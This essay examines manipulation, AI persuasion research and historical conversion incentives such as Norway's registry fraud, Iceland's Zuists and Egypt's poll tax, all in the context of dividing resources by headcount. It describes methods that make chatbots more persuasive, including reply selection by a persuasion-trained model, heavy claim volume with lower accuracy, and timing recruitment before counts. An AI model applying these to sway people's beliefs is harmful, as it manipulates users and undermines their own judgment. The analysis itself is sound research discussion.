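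Trickery accounts extend the idea of deception beyond false beliefs. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant. This explains why we call Iago a manipulator in *Othello*, but charm and peer pressure needn't involve any trick. Pressure accounts cover such cases, and their typical example is a patient who takes a drug only because refusing would upset the doctor. Most philosophers who discuss pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation, and some accept a definition that includes both trickery and pressure.

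Applied to Maya, Daniel and Ruth, the definitions give different answers:

| Manipulation is… | Maya and the footage | Daniel and the chosen arguments | Ruth's upbringing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence without any deliberation | No | No | Partly, through habits she formed before she could reason |
| Hidden influence | No, since the film's purpose is obvious | Yes, unless he knows how the system chose them | Yes in early childhood, less so later |
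| Any non-rational influence | Yes | Partly, since they are reasons but work through his fear | Mostly |
| Trickery | Only if her horror is out of proportion | Yes, if they distract him from weightier considerations | Only if the teaching is false, or her parents think it is |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes, if her parents' affection depends on her faith |

The trickery account is hard for someone enforcing a headcount to apply. Whether Maya's horror is out of proportion depends on how much the suffering of hens matters, and people disagree about that. An enforcer who ruled on it would be deciding which moral view is right, and dividing resources by number of adherents is meant to avoid that decision.

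Noggle's account avoids this difficulty by using the influencer's own standards. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls it the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept. But under this account, a preacher who terrifies children with a hell he believes in isn't manipulating them, while a cynic who preaches the same sermon is. An official applying it would need to know what each preacher believed, and the children would be equally frightened either way.

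Officials can more easily stay neutral when they judge hidden influence and pressure. They can find out whether Daniel knew how the system picked its arguments, or whether Ruth's parents threatened to disown her, without deciding if their religions are true. But this approach would allow some bad methods, because Daniel might know exactly what the system is doing and still be too lonely to resist. How often tailored messages succeed is an empirical question.

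Ruth's case is the hardest because upbringing shapes so much of what people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "global manipulation" for the radical reprogramming of most of a person's mental states, for example by brainwashing. Many philosophers who write about free will think this takes away the victim's free will. An ordinary religious childhood falls well short of that, but it affects more of a person's outlook than any advertisement could. Few adherents of any religion would remain in the count if such a childhood disqualified them. Yet if no upbringing ever disqualified anyone, factions could focus on children, who can't yet argue back.

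Factions might defend this by saying that something shapes everybody's views. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence of nudges, which are subtle changes in how choices are presented, with a story about a crowded subway car. Jones can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make the rival late for his interview. Likewise, Ruth's parents can't avoid influencing her, but that doesn't entitle a faction to design a childhood so that no one ever leaves.

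### What a headcount is supposed to measure

How much this matters depends on why we count people. One reason is respect for each person's judgment about what matters. If a preacher manipulates 500 villagers, the count records 500 judgments, but only the preacher's judgment decides what happens to 500 galaxies. This would be wrong even if his view were true. By the same reasoning, a villager who considers an honest argument and reaches a foolish conclusion should keep her full share. So should someone who thinks it over and decides to trust her rabbi, because that decision is her own.

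Another reason to count people is that their beliefs may be evidence of what is right, though they are weaker evidence when people follow the rabbi. Tomasik argues that we should treat other people's beliefs as evidence, partly because we would have started from their assumptions if we had grown up in their circumstances. He also notes that groups are more accurate than individuals on average, but lose some of this advantage when members conform to one another or to a leader.

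Suppose a question has two possible answers, and 1,001 people each have an independent 51 percent chance of choosing the right one. The majority will be right about 74 percent of the time. If they all copy one person in the group, the majority will be right only 51 percent of the time, no matter how large the group is.

Even a little copying makes the majority much less accurate. Among 1,001 independent people, the right answer leads by only about 20 votes on average. If 101 of them copy a single source and the other 900 judge for themselves, the source almost always decides the result, and the majority's accuracy falls to about 51 percent. A recruiter who won over a tenth of the population could therefore make the count nearly worthless as evidence, unless the recruiter was unusually likely to be right.

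Persuasion that gives people better reasons can have the opposite effect. If a new argument raises each person's chance of being right from 51 to 55 percent, and they all assess it separately, the majority will be right more than 99 percent of the time. These results assume that people do better than chance, which is hard to check for moral questions. If each person were right only 49 percent of the time, the majority would be right about 26 percent of the time.

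If a headcount is only evidence, handing out resources in proportion to it is also odd. Suppose the 1,001 independent people split 521 to 480. By Bayes' rule, a decision-maker who started out undecided should be about 84 percent confident in the majority's answer. Credence weighting would give that answer 84 percent of the resources, while headcount weighting would give it 52 percent. But if all 1,001 people had copied one source, the decision-maker should be only 51 percent confident in their unanimous answer, yet headcount weighting would give that answer all the resources.

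A headcount might instead be a way to keep the peace. Its success would then depend on whether people who lose converts accept how they lost them. An honest campaign can cause a war if the losing side thinks it was crooked, while manipulation that nobody discovers does no harm to the peace. Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated settlement to fighting. He suggests that settlements may fail when the two sides disagree about who would win. A faction that blames its losses on trickery may believe its real support is larger than the count, and so overestimate its chances in a fight.

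To keep the peace, an enforcer might have to ban some honest methods that rivals resent, such as preaching outside their schools. The enforcer would also have to count Ruth in full, even though her belief adds almost nothing to the evidence from her parents' beliefs, because parents of every faith would fight a rule that discounted their children.

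## How well AI systems can change minds at scale

Experiments suggest that a short text conversation with an AI model changes people's political opinions more than one with a skilled human does, although most of the effect fades within a year. There is much less evidence on moral and religious views, so it is unclear whether an AI system that reads Daniel's messages and picks arguments for joining a church would be very persuasive or merely annoy him.

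### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest test so far, with four experiments, 6,923 participants and six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

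The human persuaders had strong incentives, and some prepared extensively. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points relative to the control group, professional canvassers by 6.9 and the debaters by 8.3. The AI models moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and none of the 275 human persuaders tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

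However, a headcount records which side people are on, not how strongly they agree. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only about one point, which could have been chance. The AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to the debaters' earlier length and pace, which were about 54 words and 95 seconds per reply. Without those limits, it had written 294 words in under a second.

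In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

All this took place in typed conversations between strangers, with people who were paid to take part. Missionaries often work through friendships, shared meals and family ties. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

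### Elections and conspiracy theories

In a *Nature* study published in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for election candidates. Each participant in the American experiment (2,306 people, according to SiliconANGLE, 2025) talked to a chatbot supporting either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. A co-author told Polskie Radio that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, while the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. These shifts are about four times as large as those earlier studies found for video advertisements.

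The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where roughly 1,500 and 2,100 people took part, respectively (Scientific American). Opposition supporters there moved by up to 10 points, and about one participant in ten switched their intended vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). David Rand, a senior author, warned that intentions aren't the same as votes. The AI shifted participants' views even though they knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

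Americans may have moved less because most had already made up their minds about Trump. If so, committed believers would be harder to convert than these averages suggest.

Researchers have also tested chatbots on more stubborn beliefs, such as conspiracy theories. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* reports a 2024 study of more than 2,000 people in which conversations with a chatbot weakened belief in a chosen conspiracy theory by an average of 20 percent, and the change lasted two months. The conversations had some effect even on people who called the belief central to their worldview. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues then tried the method on 1,224 American adults who endorsed antisemitic conspiracy theories, which have deep ties to religious and ethnic identity, and again found a substantial reduction in belief. Costello, Rabb and colleagues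 (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, examined theories about events still in progress.

In these studies the chatbot argued for positions the facts supported. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue both for and against conspiracy theories. They concluded that people are no less susceptible to AI that misleads them than to AI that informs them, although debunking produced more of the very large changes in belief.

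### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared the methods a recruiter might use to make a chatbot more convincing. In their experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. The average effect was 9.4 points, and the main methods added the following:

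| Change to the AI system | Extra effect on opinion |
|---|---|
| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Training for persuasion (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 points |
| Tailoring to the individual | 0.4 points |

The training for persuasion used a second model that had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations which replies change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one the second model rated highest. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. A movement that couldn't afford the best commercial model might therefore still have an effective chatbot for recruiting. On commercial models, which their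 developers had already trained extensively, the same technique added less than a point.

Tailoring arguments to individuals did surprisingly little in the British experiments. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results suggest that Daniel's recruiter would gain little from reading his messages. But the British experiments tailored arguments using people's demographics, politics and stated reasons for their opinion, which are less revealing than years of private messages showing that Daniel is afraid of dying alone.

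The two studies differ on whether conversation itself makes AI more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage over a generic message, whereas in the British experiments conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word text. If the British result is right, an AI missionary can be more persuasive by talking with people than by giving them leaflets.

Most of the successful methods also made the AI produce more checkable claims. In the later experiments with debaters, the AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, but only 12 when slowed to human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. It isn't clear why the two are related. Each claim might add a little, one of many claims might happen to suit the listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of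 a strong case.

When the AI made more claims, they were often less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 81 percent of the AI's claims were accurate overall. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts in its arguments, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent. With the most persuasive combination of methods, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate.

Lying didn't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Errors may just be a by-product of making so many claims, in which case a faction would gain converts by skipping the fact-checking. Its audience probably wouldn't notice, since people in the later experiments who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

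Requiring AI systems to be accurate would hurt some factions more than others. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told a model to provide only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. The same instruction would restrain an AI preacher less, because nobody can fact-check whether a soul survives death. However, an AI also has fewer checkable claims to make in a debate about the soul, so its advantage over human preachers might be smaller than in a debate about hospital funding.

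### Opinions, actions and lasting adherence

An AI can change the shares through conversion only if the people it converts keep their new view until the count. If the count relies on declarations, they must also register.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on signing petitions, an action much like registering. AI models encouraged 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. Compared with neutral conversations, this encouragement increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

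Giving people information about the issue changed opinions more than any other strategy, but it was the worst of eight for getting signatures, though it still increased signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the others, including emotional appeals and getting people to plan when they would act, increased signing by 23.7 points. Opinions changed most among people who hadn't supported the cause, while signing rose most among those who had.

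Dividing resources by the number of declared adherents might therefore reward factions for using AI to register sympathizers who would otherwise have stayed uncommitted. To register an opponent, a faction would also have to change that person's mind.

For moral judgments, the main evidence is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a small experiment at the University of Hong Kong. On a nine-point scale, 53 people rated how immoral it was to do things like promote a relative despite her poor performance as a manager. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above five and raise those below five. Judgments moved in the intended direction, and the change was still present two weeks later. The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 where the chatbot argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.0 where it argued for leniency.

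The paper describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but its own tests found no significant difference between the ratings just after the conversation and those at the follow-up. The chatbot also nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice, so drift could explain some of the effect. The control ratings started at an average of 5.4, so they wouldn't reveal much of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out. Even so, judging a manager less harshly is a much smaller change than adopting a new moral view.

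No published experiment appears to have used AI to convert people to a religion and then checked whether they stayed. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that robot preachers weaken religious commitment, which would make them poor missionaries. Churches are still experimenting with AI. *Godbots* (Open Forum, 2026) describes the "Apostle Stephen", a chatbot run by the Redeemed Christian Church of God. When the writer asked it about congregations in Coventry, it asked for his name, email address and phone number, and kept asking after he declined.

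The best evidence on how long persuasion lasts comes from a follow-up of people who had talked to debaters, canvassers and AI models. In September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of them rated the same proposals again. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect when participants made a new decision about giving four and a half months later.

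| What AI was trying to change | Effect soon after the conversation | Effect at the latest follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on British policies | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after about ten months |
| Donations from a £1 bonus | 21.3 pence | None detectable after four and a half months |
| Petition signing | 12.8 to 19.7 percentage points | No follow-up reported |
| Ratings of immoral acts | 0.5 to 1.3 points on a nine-point scale | About the same after two weeks |
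| Religious affiliation | Not measured | Not measured |

These figures may understate what a determined faction could achieve, because participants usually discussed a proposal only once. A religious convert may join a congregation that repeats its message every week, and an AI companion could repeat it every day. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of more than 30,000 turns from repeated conversations with the same people, which researchers can use to study how such influence develops.

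### Influence that nobody intends

People also ask AI models for advice about religion when no faction is trying to recruit them. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who had belonged to one religion all their life and felt drawn to another. The researchers asked 20 models for their thoughts on every possible switch among 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics. GPT-5.4 scored each reply from 1 (strong discouragement) to 7 (strong encouragement), and its scores agreed closely with those of six human raters.

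No model openly urged anyone to convert, but all of them treated some religions differently from others. On average, they were more supportive of becoming Catholic, Bahá'í or Sikh than of leaving those religions. They were less supportive of becoming an atheist, an agnostic or a Jehovah's Witness than of leaving those groups. Israelsen and colleagues don't call this bias, because some differences might be justified. Discouraging someone from joining a religion that doesn't accept converts, for example, could be good advice.

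The study scored replies, not what people did after reading them, but even a small effect could matter when resources are divided by headcount. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. If slanted advice led one in a thousand of them to change religion, 900,000 people would switch without a recruiter, and about as many galaxies would be put to a different use.

The models didn't all favour the same religions, so their leanings might partly balance out if people used many different models. But Israelsen and colleagues cite market data giving OpenAI's GPT models about 77 percent of direct use worldwide, so the leanings of GPT models would largely determine the overall effect.

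*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) uses the term "belief offloading" for letting an AI system take over the work of forming and maintaining one's beliefs. If many people offloaded their beliefs to the same model, the number of adherents would lose much of its value as evidence, as it does when a tenth of the population copies one source.

It isn't yet clear whether reliance on AI makes people's opinions more alike. Teng and colleagues warn of a loss of diversity, but their experiment didn't measure it. Widely used models could instead preserve differences by agreeing with whatever each user already thinks. Most models in the religion study tended to encourage the switch the user proposed, although Anthropic's tended to discourage it.

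A model's own answers can also change over a long conversation. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) surveyed models after extended dialogues and found more support for moral relativism and for the idea that nature is conscious. If users followed their models, people who began with different religions might end up with similar beliefs.

### What AI changes in a conversion race

None of these experiments reports the cost of winning a convert, but the pay rates in the debater study allow a rough estimate. Participants received about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a 14-minute conversation. A debater's basic pay of £30 an hour adds £7, before bonuses and research time. If running the AI costs almost nothing, replacing the debater with AI lowers the cost of a conversation from £9.80 to £2.80. Since the AI is also more persuasive, the cost of moving someone's opinion by one point falls from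 about £1.18 to £0.22.

Suppose an average shift of one point meant one convert per hundred conversations. Each lasting convert would then cost about £150, based on the 1.9-point shift that remained after ten months. The uncertainty in that effect alone gives a range from £85 to £700. Religious commitments are surely harder to change than opinions about British policy, but even a cost a thousand times higher would be tiny compared with the value of a galaxy.

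In this estimate, the remaining cost is entirely for the listener's attention. Factions could avoid paying for it by reaching people who already talk to chatbots, but they would still have to find willing listeners. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through long, fact-filled political conversations outside a paid survey. As AI gets cheaper, factions may therefore compete less to hire good persuaders and more to reach an audience, which would favour those that own popular apps or already have people's trust.

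AI also allows much faster recruitment. Human recruiters would need about 930,000 years of full-time work to spend 14 minutes with each of the world's 8 billion people. An AI system can hold many conversations at once, so a faction with enough computing power could reach a large population in the last weeks before the count date, when officials count adherents to set the shares.

Because persuasion fades quickly, factions have a reason to wait until just before adherents are counted to win converts. That reason is stronger if shares belong to views rather than to individuals, since a faction would then keep a convert's share even if the convert soon changed back.

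### Whether rival persuaders cancel out

If every faction has equally good AI recruiters, their efforts might leave each faction's share of adherents unchanged. AI has persuaded people towards both Harris and Trump, and both towards and away from conspiracy theories. In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, later corrections reversed the effect of conversations that promoted a conspiracy theory. A rival's recruiter might likewise undo a conversion, if it can reach the convert.

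But equal access to AI wouldn't necessarily give every view an equal chance. The pro-Harris chatbot had a larger effect than the pro-Trump one, and a commentary quoted by Nature Asia warns that even models told to be truthful can spread more inaccuracies for one side than another because their knowledge is uneven. Developers can also choose which positions their models will argue for. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories, which is welcome, but a developer could make its model refuse to promote an unpopular religion in the same way. Followers of that religion could instead use a small open model trained for persuasion, though it might be weaker.

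AI persuasion could change who holds each view without changing the totals. Suppose AI recruiters trick 1,000 people into moving from view A to view B, and another 1,000 into moving from B to A. Each view keeps the same number of adherents, but 2,000 people now direct their shares of resources according to beliefs they acquired through deception. If the headcount is meant to respect each person's judgment, the errors in one direction don't cancel out those in the other.

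There is little sign so far that people discount what AI tells them. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, an AI that argued against unfounded beliefs was equally persuasive whether the researchers described it as an AI or as a human expert. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. But these experiments can't show how people would react after years of unwanted AI missionaries, whom they might learn to ignore as they ignore most advertising.

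AI could also help people reason. The debunking conversations left many people with fewer false beliefs and had a large positive effect on what participants shared in mock social media posts. Conversations promoting conspiracy theories had little effect on those posts. In a conversion race, an AI adviser that set out the best arguments for and against A, B and C could help Maya more than any recruiter. A faction would have reason to pay for such an adviser only if it expected to do well in the comparison.

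## Proselytizing, paid membership and forced conversion

A faction that can't persuade Maya might pay her to register, add her name to its list without asking, or threaten her until she signs. If officials only count the names on a list, each method brings the faction the same R/N as an honest argument. There are therefore four ways to raise a count:

- Sincere recruitment: someone comes to hold the view and registers for that reason. Proselytizing is the organized form of this.
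- Payment: someone registers in return for money, food, a job or another benefit that has nothing to do with whether the view is right.
- False registration: the faction enters someone who never agreed to join.
- Force: someone registers because of violence or a threat, which makes it a coerced conversion.

The methods can overlap, as when a mission school attracts a family with free lessons and then convinces the children. Manipulated converts should be grouped with sincere recruits because they believe what they declare, however badly the recruiter behaved. The other three methods can put names on a register without changing anyone's beliefs, so they would add far fewer people to a count of sincere believers. Existing counts mostly rely on registers, and some governments use those registers to set payments to religious groups.

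### Names from the Oslo telephone directory

Norway subsidizes religious groups according to their membership. Prosecutors accused the Catholic diocese of Oslo, which keeps the national list of Catholics, of searching telephone directories for immigrants whose names suggested they came from Catholic countries. According to The Local's *Norway's Catholic Church fined for fraud over membership* (2016), the diocese added these people to its list between 2011 and 2014, sometimes without their knowledge. The Local's *Norway sends Catholic church $5m bill* (2015) put the suspect registrations in the thousands and the subsidies at 50 million kroner, then about $6 million.

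In December 2017 the Oslo City Court fined the diocese 2 million kroner and acquitted a former church manager. News outlets disagreed about what the court had decided. NewsInEnglish.no's *Catholic diocese convicted of fraud* (2017) reported a fraud conviction, while *Norway*, a report by the Catholic news agency AgenSIR that relied on the diocese, said there had been no fraud, only a lack of control. Norway's Supreme Court refused to hear a final appeal over repayment, which left the diocese owing about 100 million kroner, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *Catholics must pay for fraud* (2019).

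The diocese apologized for its "telephone catalogue methods" but denied serious and intentional fraud (NewsInEnglish.no). It said many Catholics had arrived from 2004 on, especially from Poland, and that it had to serve them without receiving grants for them because they weren't registered (The Local). It also maintained that its real community was larger than its official membership (AgenSIR).

This defence has some force if a count is meant to measure belief. A Polish builder who attends Mass every Sunday but has never filled in a form is missing from the list, and adding him makes it more accurate. But a telephone directory can't distinguish him from a Polish atheist with a similar surname, and registering either man changes only the records. Even the builder might not want a bishop to decide where his share goes.

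The penalties also did little to discourage a group that expected to escape detection. Suppose a group gains 100 million kroner by false registration and, if caught, must return it and pay a fine of 2 million. With a 90 percent chance of being caught, its expected gain is still 8.2 million (10 million minus 1.8 million in expected fines). It would break even only if that chance were about 98 percent. This ignores legal costs and damage to reputation, which were probably considerable for a church.

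Norway could demand its kroner back years later, but a galaxy would be harder to recover once a faction had put it to religious use. Officials could make the count safer by contacting each person before allocating a share. This would stop most false registration, though someone who had accepted payment to join would still confirm the entry.

### Iceland's refund for joining

Iceland's government pays parish fees to the Evangelical Lutheran Church and other recognized religious organizations for each member aged 16 or over. According to Statistics Iceland, a population count on 1 December determines the membership numbers, and the government has paid no fees for unaffiliated people since 2009. Someone who leaves the national church without joining another group therefore stops the government's payment for them but can't redirect it.

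In late 2015, the Zuists, a group that claimed to follow the religion of ancient Sumer, offered a way around this by promising to refund the fee to anyone over 16 who registered with them. Iceland Monitor's *Icelanders flocking to the Zuist religion* (2015) appeared on 1 December, the date of the annual count. Iceland Monitor's *Over 3000 Icelanders turn to Zuist religion* (2016) reports that the National Registry later found that 3,176 people had left the national church for Zuism during the year.

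The Zuists sometimes met to read Sumerian poetry, but they openly wanted the government to stop funding religion and to abolish its register of citizens' beliefs (KPBS (2015)). Politicians who supported the Lutheran church replied that people were joining to save money, and called on the state to deregister the group (International Business Times). The tax authorities warned that members would owe income tax on any refund.

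Probably few of the 3,176 had begun to worship Sumerian gods, but some may have sincerely agreed with the Zuists that the state shouldn't fund religion. Their registration would then have expressed a real conviction, though under a misleading name. The registration figures don't distinguish people who joined in protest from those who joined for the refund.

Iceland has a partial test of sincerity. According to the US State Department's *2023 Report on International Religious Freedom*, a registered group must have a core of members who take part in its activities, support its values and pay church taxes. This rule might exclude an organization with no real believers, but it wouldn't stop a group with fifty sincere members from paying a million others to join, unless officials tested the paid members too.

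The refund also suggests how factions could pay for future shares without spending much now. If Daniel only wants a long and comfortable life, C could offer him one of the billions of stars in his galaxy, and everything he needs to live near it, in exchange for registering. C would keep the other stars. Rivals might offer two stars or a thousand, but Daniel has little use for a second star, so competition wouldn't necessarily raise the amount needed to recruit him by much. A faction's present wealth wouldn't limit this kind of recruitment, as long as courts or other institutions could enforce promises about shares nobody had received yet.

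Whether this is objectionable depends on what the count is for. If headcount weighting is meant to give people equal property, Daniel may use his share as he likes, and he may consider one star a good trade. If it is meant to measure what people think is right, his registration is no evidence about C. Officials could protect both purposes by letting people openly sell the use of their shares without changing the view they are counted under.

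### What a Protestant mission changed

Sincere recruitment has an advantage over payment because a convinced adherent needs no further reward to stay. The best test of whether missionary teaching has lasting effects comes from the Philippines, where Bryan, Choi and Karlan (2021, *Randomizing religion*) studied an evangelical Protestant programme that taught Christian values and theology to thousands of very poor households. The researchers assigned the programme at random, so they could attribute later differences between the households to the teaching.

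Six months after the programme ended, the households that had received it were more religious and had higher incomes than the others. Exploratory analysis suggested that the teaching might have raised incomes by increasing perseverance. But the two groups did not differ significantly in consumption, food security or life satisfaction, and participants rated their relative economic position lower than the other households did.

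After thirty months, the households that had received the teaching no longer differed from the others in how intensely religious they were, but they were still less likely to be Catholic and more likely to be Protestant. A count of religious affiliation would therefore have recorded a lasting gain for Protestants.

When AI changed people's political opinions, the changes mostly didn't last this well, perhaps because a church also gives its converts new friends and a public identity. The two kinds of study differ in too many ways to show why, but factions would have reason to combine cheap AI persuasion with local congregations.

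The Philippine programme drew its new Protestants largely from Catholicism, another branch of Christianity. Under headcount weighting, it would have moved shares between two groups that agree about much of what matters. An increase in converts' incomes would be a real benefit beyond that transfer, but it wouldn't show that either group's theology was truer.

### Offers, threats and a tax on non-members

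Most people would object more to a mission that threatened households than to one that paid them. But the distinction isn't always obvious. A government that taxes followers of B and exempts converts to A both imposes a cost and offers a benefit.

Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* traces much of the modern discussion to the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay of the same name. A threat is a proposal to make people worse off if they refuse, while an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they agree. To tell them apart, we need a baseline situation to compare the proposal with. Nozick distinguished two such baselines, what would normally happen and what morality requires.

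In Nozick's example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason. One day he says he won't beat the slave the next morning if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, because the slave can escape a beating, but it is a threat compared with what the slave is entitled to, because nobody should beat him at all. Nozick thought we should compare the proposal with whichever of these courses of events the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer a life without beatings, so the owner is threatening him.

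The same test can sort proposals that a faction might make to followers of B. These classifications apply Nozick's distinction to new cases:

| Proposal | Compared with what normally happens | Compared with what people are entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| A pays £100 to anyone who registers | Offer | Offer |
| A burns the homes of people who refuse to register | Threat | Threat |
| A government that has long taxed B's followers exempts those who join A | Offer | Threat, if nobody should pay extra tax for their religion |
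| A feeds starving people only if they register | Offer | Threat, if A owes them food anyway |
| Officials give a galaxy only to people who join A | Offer, since nobody has owned a galaxy before | Threat, since headcount weighting gives everyone a share |

The last case shows why the normal course of events is a poor baseline for future resources. People normally own no galaxies, so almost any terms look generous by comparison. Headcount weighting provides a better baseline because it entitles each person to R/N, whichever view they hold. By that baseline, anyone who makes the share conditional on joining a faction is making a threat.

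In Alan Wertheimer's theory, as Kiener explains it, a proposal coerces someone only if it is wrongful and the person is also morally entitled to give in. A threat to trample your flowers doesn't entitle you to kill someone, but a threat to cut off your arm may entitle you to damage a car. Registering under a false belief harms others much less than killing does, so a fairly small threat might be enough to excuse it.

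*Payment in challenge studies*, an article on paying people to take part in medical research, gives a slightly different version of Wertheimer's test. In this version, a proposal is coercive only if it leaves people worse off than they would otherwise be and gives them no reasonable alternative to accepting it. The article concludes that payment is hard to regard as coercive, because it leaves people better off in one way and they can still decline.

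Some philosophers think this is too simple. Kiener describes Joel Feinberg's example of a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the child's mother has sex with him. The millionaire didn't cause the illness, but Feinberg considers the offer coercive because the alternative is unacceptable. David Zimmerman takes a narrower view, on which an offer can be coercive if the person making it prevents the other from reaching a better situation. On Zimmerman's account, a faction that offers starving people food for registration would be coercing them if it had blocked other aid. Feinberg could consider the offer coercive even if the faction had nothing to do with the famine.

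Millum and Garnett (2019), in *How Payment For Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, try to resolve the disagreement by separating coercion that undermines consent, and so makes an agreement unenforceable, from what they call "coercion as subjection". In earlier work that Kiener summarizes, Garnett distinguished the wrong of threatening people from the bad situation of people so constrained that they must accept dire offers. An enforcer of a headcount could use this distinction by cancelling registrations made under threat and protecting the poor from having to sell theirs.

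It would make sense to readily cancel registrations made under threat. If someone threatens to break Maya's windows unless she joins A, restoring her to B burdens the public very little and takes away A's reward, even though a court might not excuse a serious crime committed under the same threat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wertheimer allowed for different baselines depending on what is at issue, so the standard for correcting a register needn't be the standard for punishing the person who made the threat.

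### The poll tax in medieval Egypt

For more than a thousand years, Egypt had a tax much like the third case in the table. Most Egyptians were Coptic Christians when Arab armies conquered the country in 641. The new rulers charged every free adult Christian man an annual poll tax, but dropped it if he became a Muslim. Converts had to declare their faith before the authorities, take an Arabic name and become the client of an Arab patron, according to *Identity Taxation*, a post on the political history blog Broadstreet.

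From about 750, the tax was one dinar (4.25 grams of gold) for the poor, two for people of middle income and four for the rich. Over the next two centuries, it took roughly 8 percent of a low wage and 10 percent of a middling one, but a negligible fraction of a high one. Poorer Christians therefore had much more reason to convert than rich ones.

About 16 percent of Egyptian villages had a church or monastery by 1200, and only 3 percent did by 1500. These figures are a rough guide to the number of Christians, who were about 7 percent of the population in the censuses of 1848 and 1868. Conversion to Islam seems to explain most of the decline, since Arab immigration was small and Christians had slightly more children than Muslims in the nineteenth-century censuses.

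Differences between districts suggest that the tax contributed to conversion. Before 1100, some districts charged more than others. In 1200, villages in the high-tax districts were 15 percentage points less likely to have a Coptic church or monastery, and by 1500 the difference was 38 points. In the nineteenth century, people from those districts were still about 16 points less likely to be Copts. But the early tax records survive for only four of the country's 42 districts, and local officials who collected the tax strictly may have encouraged conversion in other ways.

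The tax also left a richer Christian minority. In 1848 and 1868, 33 percent of employed Coptic men had white-collar jobs, compared with 14 percent of Muslim men. This is probably partly because poor Christians had converted in greater numbers centuries before. Each group also kept apprenticeships largely to its own members, which would have preserved the gap.

Historians still disagree about when and why most Egyptians converted. Some emphasize the tax, others the suppression of revolts, later persecution or the appeal of Islam itself. Persecution alone doesn't easily explain why poorer Christians were more likely to convert, or why their numbers fell most where the tax was high. The tax could have been one of several causes.

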